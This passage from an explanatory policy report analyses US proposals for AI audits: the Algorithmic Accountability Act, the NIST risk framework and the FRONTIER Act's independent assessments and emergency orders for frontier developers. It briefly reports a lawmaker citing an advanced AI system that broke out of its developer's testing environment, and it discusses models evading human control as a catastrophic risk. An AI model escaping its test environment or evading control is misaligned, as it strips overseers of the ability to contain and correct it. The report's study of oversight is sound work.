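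Other critics thought the bill was too strict. In 2019, the Center for Data Innovation objected that it held algorithms to a higher standard than human decision-makers. The current text partly meets this objection by requiring a company to describe the process the software replaces, including its known harms. If the recruiters had passed 18% of women, the chain could show the software was an improvement. But an employer that uses only recruiters to hire would not have to assess them, so algorithms would still be held to a higher standard.

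Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced a competing bill on the same day as Clarke. He argued that a "patchwork" of state AI rules would deter investment, Broadband Breakfast reported. His bill would stop states from regulating AI for five years, with some exceptions, whereas Clarke's would leave state law in place and add federal duties. Under Clarke's bill, a company that operates nationally could have to prepare several similar assessments. The bill directs the FTC to coordinate with state regulators, but that would help only if the states agreed to accept the same paperwork.

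Clarke has also sponsored a bill that comes much closer to an audit mandate. AGORA's *HR 6356 Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) includes a section on evaluations before deployment and impact assessments afterwards. A summary of the Senate version by Congress.wiki (2025) describes the evaluations as independent and mandatory, with safeguards against conflicts of interest. That bill would add independent evaluation, the middle link in NTIA's accountability chain. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would produce information and attach penalties to it, but leave independent evaluation optional.

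### The NIST framework

Congress asked NIST for a voluntary framework in a law that took effect in January 2021, and NIST published the AI RMF two years later. It applies to any kind of AI and any size of organisation. It divides AI risk management into four functions, which NIST breaks down into 19 categories and 72 more specific outcomes.

*Govern* covers policies, responsibilities and training, so the retail chain would decide who is responsible for the résumé software and who can switch it off. Under *map*, it would write down what the software is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Under *measure*, it would test the software, including for bias, and track the results over time. Under *manage*, it would decide whether to go ahead, which risks to deal with first and what to do if the software fails. NIST expects organisations to repeat these steps and treats governance as part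 of all of them.

The framework's main advice on independence, in its measure function, is that regular assessments should involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or independent assessors". Because of the "and/or", the chain could use a data scientist from its logistics department, which NTIA would not have called independent. NIST recognises that independent review makes testing more effective and can reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest, but leaves the choice of reviewer to the organisation.

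An organisation cannot pass or fail the NIST framework. NIST says the suggested actions are not a checklist or a fixed sequence, and the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". If an employer's software produced a gap of nine percentage points between men and women, the employer could drop the software, or accept the gap, write down its reasons and keep using it. Either way, it could truthfully say that it had followed the framework. NIST does not license assessors, inspect companies or penalise those that ignore the framework.

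Supporters such as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce value the NIST framework's flexibility, since a hospital and a games company face different risks. NIST also had good reason not to set risk limits, because Congress had not delegated that choice to it. But this flexibility becomes a problem when a company cites the framework as evidence that its product is safe. An auditor could use the framework's 72 outcomes to examine whether the company has a sensible process, but would need a separate standard to judge the product.

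NIST adapts the framework to particular uses through *profiles*. The main one, the Generative AI Profile of July 2024, covers systems that produce text, images and other content. It lists 12 risks, including help with making weapons and false statements presented as fact, and suggests about 200 actions, which are also voluntary.

### How voluntary guidance gains force

A customer such as the retail chain can make the AI RMF binding on its vendor by requiring the vendor to follow it in their contract. In November 2023, Senators Jerry Moran and Mark Warner introduced the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, which would have required federal agencies to use the framework and provided for contract language that held their suppliers to it. The bill did not become law. Such contract terms work best if they name specific actions and documents, because a general promise to follow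 the framework is hard to enforce.

Colorado and Texas have written NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) into legal defences. As passed in 2024, Colorado's AI Act protected a company that found and fixed its own violation, for example through red-teaming or internal review, and otherwise complied with the latest version of the AI RMF or a comparable framework. A 2025 Texas law contains a similar defence for a company that finds a violation through internal review while substantially complying with the framework's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. Following NIST's guidance remains voluntary, and neither defence requires an outside audit. In a dispute, though, a state attorney general or a judge would have to decide whether a company had complied with a document that NIST did not write as a test. Some companies may hire an outside assessor to have better evidence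 of compliance.

The two opposing bills of September 2025 both rely on NIST. Baumgartner's bill would align the federal government's own risk management with NIST's guidance, and Clarke's would have the FTC consult NIST on its rules. LegisLetter states that impact assessments under Clarke's bill must follow NIST's best practices, but in the Senate text that instruction applies only to testing for privacy risks, and only to existing "relevant" standards.

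### The framework since January 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had given NIST's work a more important role. It called for the guidance that became the Generative AI Profile. It also directed the Department of Homeland Security to build the AI RMF into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power and water, and directed other officials to then take steps towards making those guidelines mandatory. Developers of the most powerful models had to report the results of their own red-teaming to the government. The order contained no general requirement for independent audits, but its infrastructure provision could have made some of NIST's advice binding.

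President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he ordered a review of everything agencies had done under it. The revocation ended the instruction to make the infrastructure guidelines mandatory and removed the basis for the reporting requirement. The AI RMF remained in place because it is based on the earlier act of Congress, and the Generative AI Profile remained available as guidance.

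The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then recommended that NIST revise the framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Supporters of the change wanted federal guidance on AI to stay out of political disputes. Some edits would be simple, such as those to the govern function's category on workforce diversity and inclusion and the measure function's outcome on environmental impact. The outcome on evaluating fairness and bias, which is the part of the framework most relevant to the résumé software, is harder to classify, and the plan did not specify whether to remove it. If NIST removed it, employers would still have to obey the laws against discrimination but would have less voluntary guidance on how to detect it.

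A revision would also affect the states, because Colorado's 2024 act and the Texas law refer to the latest version of NIST's documents. NIST could therefore change what a company must do to qualify for the defence without a vote in either legislature. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, so the framework could lose the legal force that state laws give it.

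The Action Plan set no deadline for the revision. NIST had already planned a formal review of the framework by 2028. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also within NIST, has taken on the separate job of testing advanced models. In May 2026, LegisLetter still listed the AI RMF as a voluntary framework.

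## Required audits for the largest AI developers

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would require some AI companies to hire outside auditors, unlike the Algorithmic Accountability Act and the NIST framework. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two other Republicans and two other Democrats.

The bill covers a much narrower set of harms than NTIA considered. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. An AI model must contribute to the incident by helping someone make or release a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control. Software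 that ranks job applicants unfairly, for example, would not trigger an audit.

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released for comment on 4 June, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft called for audits of the leading developers every six months and a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

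Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced the provisions on frontier developers as a separate bill. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters credited researchers and civil society groups with improving the draft. Representative Erin Houchin pointed to an advanced system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

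### Which companies the bill covers

A general-purpose model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. Whether it needs an audit depends on the combined revenue and AI development spending of the company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months. A *large* frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A *very large* one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

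Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, have each trained a frontier model. Alder has had $400 million in revenue and spent $2.5 billion on AI, so it is large. Birch has had $18 billion in revenue and spent $30 billion on AI, so it is very large.

A company has to meet both financial thresholds to enter a tier. Birch would have stayed in Alder's tier if its revenue had been $4.9 billion, however much it spent. A laboratory that spent $12 billion and sold almost nothing would not need an audit. This is strange because the bill also tries to control the risks from models that developers use only internally.

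Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Alder and Birch would also have to register with the department, send it regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and publish safety frameworks explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks.

### Compliance audits and adequacy assessments

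Alder would need a compliance audit every year. Suppose Alder promises in its framework to test each model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to delay the release if the model scores above 60 on a certain test. The auditor would check whether Alder ran the test and delayed the release if the score was above 60. Alder could pass even if experts thought the limit should have been 30, because the auditor would not have to judge whether the framework was good enough. The AFL-CIO had criticized certificates for the same weakness in 2023. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could rule out the worst ones.

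Birch would need the yearly audit and an adequacy assessment at least every six months. An independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor with a federal licence, would judge whether Birch's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards were good enough. The IVO could object to the limit of 60 itself.

| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Large and very large developers | Very large developers only |
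| Question | Did the company follow its own framework? | Do the framework and safeguards keep the risk acceptable? |
| Examiner | A competent third party, with no licence | A licensed IVO |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who gets the report first | The developer | The developer and the Commerce Department, at the same time |
| Must the examiner report an imminent catastrophic risk? | No | Yes, within 72 hours |

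The bill also gives the IVO a test for whether safeguards are adequate, which NTIA never supplied. They are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose Birch expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits, and the IVO estimates a 10% chance of an accident that costs $100 billion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so on a simple calculation the model passes. Few people would accept that risk, and an IVO could reasonably give more weight to deaths or to the worst outcomes. But the bill does not direct it to, and Birch would supply much of the evidence about benefits.

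Each IVO would also propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence. This would let assessment start before the field agrees on standards, but two IVOs could reach different verdicts on the same company.

The two duties would start at different times. Alder and Birch would have to hire compliance auditors within a year of the bill becoming law. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the rules for IVOs, but the bill sets no date for licensing the first one. Birch's duty to hire an IVO would begin up to a year after a licensed IVO had room for a client, and would never begin if no qualified organisation applied for a licence. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the supply and independence of IVOs.

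### Access, reports and corrective action

Auditors and IVOs would both have a right to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. Alder could require its auditor to read sensitive material on Alder's premises without taking notes. Birch could impose only "narrowly tailored" security rules on its IVO. The IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report.

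The companies would publish a summary and a redacted copy of each report within 30 days. They could remove trade secrets, security details and several other kinds of information, but would have to describe and justify each redaction. For IVO reports, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general could ask the Commerce Department to review a redaction that seemed too broad. The bill is less clear about compliance audits, because one clause gives federal officials only the redacted report, while another requires the developer to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of anything it redacts.

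Suppose Birch's IVO finds that the company's safeguards against biological misuse are easy to bypass, and recommends a fix. Birch has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The IVO then has seven days to say whether that is enough. Birch must send its response and the IVO's opinion to the Commerce Department within 30 days of receiving the original report. The department can also order an extra assessment at any time.

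The bill does not clearly require Birch to make the fix. It punishes a developer that fails to hire an IVO, denies it access or does not respond to its report, but the list of violations does not cover a developer that responds by refusing. The department's rules, which must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", could close this gap. Otherwise, getting Birch to make the fix would depend on publicity and the threat of an emergency order.

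### Penalties and emergency orders

A developer that broke the audit rules would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. Birch's revenue averages $6 billion a year, so a violation that lasted a full year could cost it about 6% of a year's revenue. The US attorney general could bring the case, as could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports.

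The Secretary of Commerce could also restrict or suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. These consequences are far stronger than any that NTIA proposed for a bad audit.

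No other federal official, including the President, could limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's emergency procedure. This would protect companies from improvised bans, but a badly drafted definition in the bill could also prevent the government from acting under another law.

### What would happen to state laws

States could no longer adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, third-party audits of how developers manage those risks, or incident reporting. This would probably displace an Illinois law that requires audits and much of California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 matter for AI governance well beyond the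 state. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect children, and set conditions for their own purchases.

The bill appears to displace fewer state laws than the June draft, but it displaces them permanently. The preemption clause would apply as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. Unless courts decide that "new" obligations exclude those already in force, large developers could spend that year with fewer legal duties than they had before.

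### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Under both duties, the developer would choose its examiner and, in practice, pay for the work. The bill bars a compliance auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and from making any payment that depends on the result. It has no such payment ban for IVOs, but an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry to get a licence, and the Commerce Department would write rules on conflicts of interest and funding.

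A ban on paying for good results does not remove the pressure to produce them. If Birch accounts for 40% of an IVO's income, the IVO knows it would lose that income if Birch moved to a competitor. The bill does not limit how often a developer may switch or require it to explain why. Because there are only a handful of very large developers, most IVOs would depend on one or two clients. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, called the bill a meaningful step forward but thought it lacked truly independent verification.

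The best safeguard is the Commerce Department's power to order a second assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. An IVO that was too lenient would risk exposure by a competitor. The department also receives each report at the same time as the developer, so Birch could not have the final version softened before officials saw it. Both protections depend on the department having the staff and the will to use them. It would be simpler for the department to assign IVOs and pay them from a levy on developers. Under the bill, developers already pay fees to cover the cost of registration, so a levy would not be a big change.

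### Immunity for assessors

If a model that an IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, people could sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury that resulted from its wilful misconduct. The plaintiff would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed its legal obligations could not be guilty of it.

Some protection is reasonable, because a firm with 60 employees could not pay for a $5 billion accident and would probably struggle to insure against one. Without immunity, the most careful organisations might stay out of the market. Fear of lawsuits could also push assessors towards narrow yes-or-no checks, as ForHumanity suggested in its advice to NTIA.

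But the bill protects IVOs more than this argument requires. If an IVO knowingly hid a weakness and the model then caused $3 billion in damage without injuring anyone, the property owners could not sue the IVO. The bill prohibits IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting their findings but sets no fine for doing so. The IVO could lose its licence, and general laws against lying to the government would still apply. The bill could instead cap damages for honest mistakes and impose full liability for deliberate deception, which would still protect careful assessors.

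The department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. This gives IVOs an incentive to be strict, and a cautious one would list every weakness it could find. But its client would prefer a short list and can leave at any time, while the department may not discover a mistake for years.

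### The computing threshold

The threshold of 10^26 operations may already be too high. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less computation than that. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), an Anthropic researcher clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it is close to the quantity the bill would measure. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of the models.

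One model above the threshold would make Anthropic a frontier developer. But the bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models, so the required framework and the examinations based on it would not have to cover the company's other models, even if some were nearly as capable. An emergency order could normally cover those models only if they derived from a model already under such an order. The bill would not apply at all to a company that kept all its models below 10^26 operations.

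The Commerce Department could raise the threshold, but only Congress could lower it. The bill also requires the department to set the threshold at the level that best captures dangerous models, taking into account improvements in algorithms. These requirements conflict, because better algorithms let developers build the same capabilities with less computation. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every year, and a model takes 4 × 10^26 operations in 2026, an equally capable model will take 10^26 in 2028 and fall outside the definition.

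Representative Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, praised the bill for sparing start-ups. Its revenue and spending tests already exempt small companies from audits, so Congress could let the department lower the computing threshold, or add a test of what a model can do, without making any start-up hire an auditor. This weakens the argument that the threshold should only be allowed to rise so that a future regulator can't extend the law to small companies.

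A better measure is hard to find. Kaplan discusses pretraining loss as a possible basis for limits on AI development. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so it does not reflect what the model learns in the later reinforcement learning stage and would also miss some dangerous abilities.

### The voluntary route

The executive branch has so far relied on developers' cooperation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with developers. These tests can show whether a model helps with cyberattacks or weapons, but they do not audit the company's controls, and a developer may decline to take part. In its legislative framework of March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress set a national standard to override many state AI laws, but the recommendations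 did not bind any developer. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, kept the voluntary approach.

Some developers have volunteered for closer inspection. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. This access could be deeper than an IVO would get under the bill, and the plan would not require Congress to act. But Anthropic could end the arrangement, and its competitors would not have to copy it. The House text would put a new Under Secretary for AI Security in charge of licensing IVOs but does not mention CAISI, so Commerce would have to work out how the Under Secretary's role and CAISI's fit together.

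### Supporters and opponents

OpenAI endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act in September 2026. The company had backed state AI laws before, but CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described the endorsement as its first support for a federal requirement that third parties assess developers' work.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Under the bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers periodically, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

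*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to revise the draft. Part of the criticism also applies to the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same damage and casualty figures and makes its emergency procedure the only one available for imminent catastrophic risks.

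At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would have five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may be used to improve AI, and controls on the overall pace of development. The plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

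In 2023, trade groups objected that audits would burden start-ups. That objection largely does not apply to the FRONTIER Act, because its thresholds exempt small companies. The groups also complained about the lack of agreed standards, which remains a problem under the Act because each IVO would propose its own methods.

Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act by early December 2026. As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action on the bill after its referral to two House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*,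 expects them to be more willing to regulate AI. However, President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a new bill.
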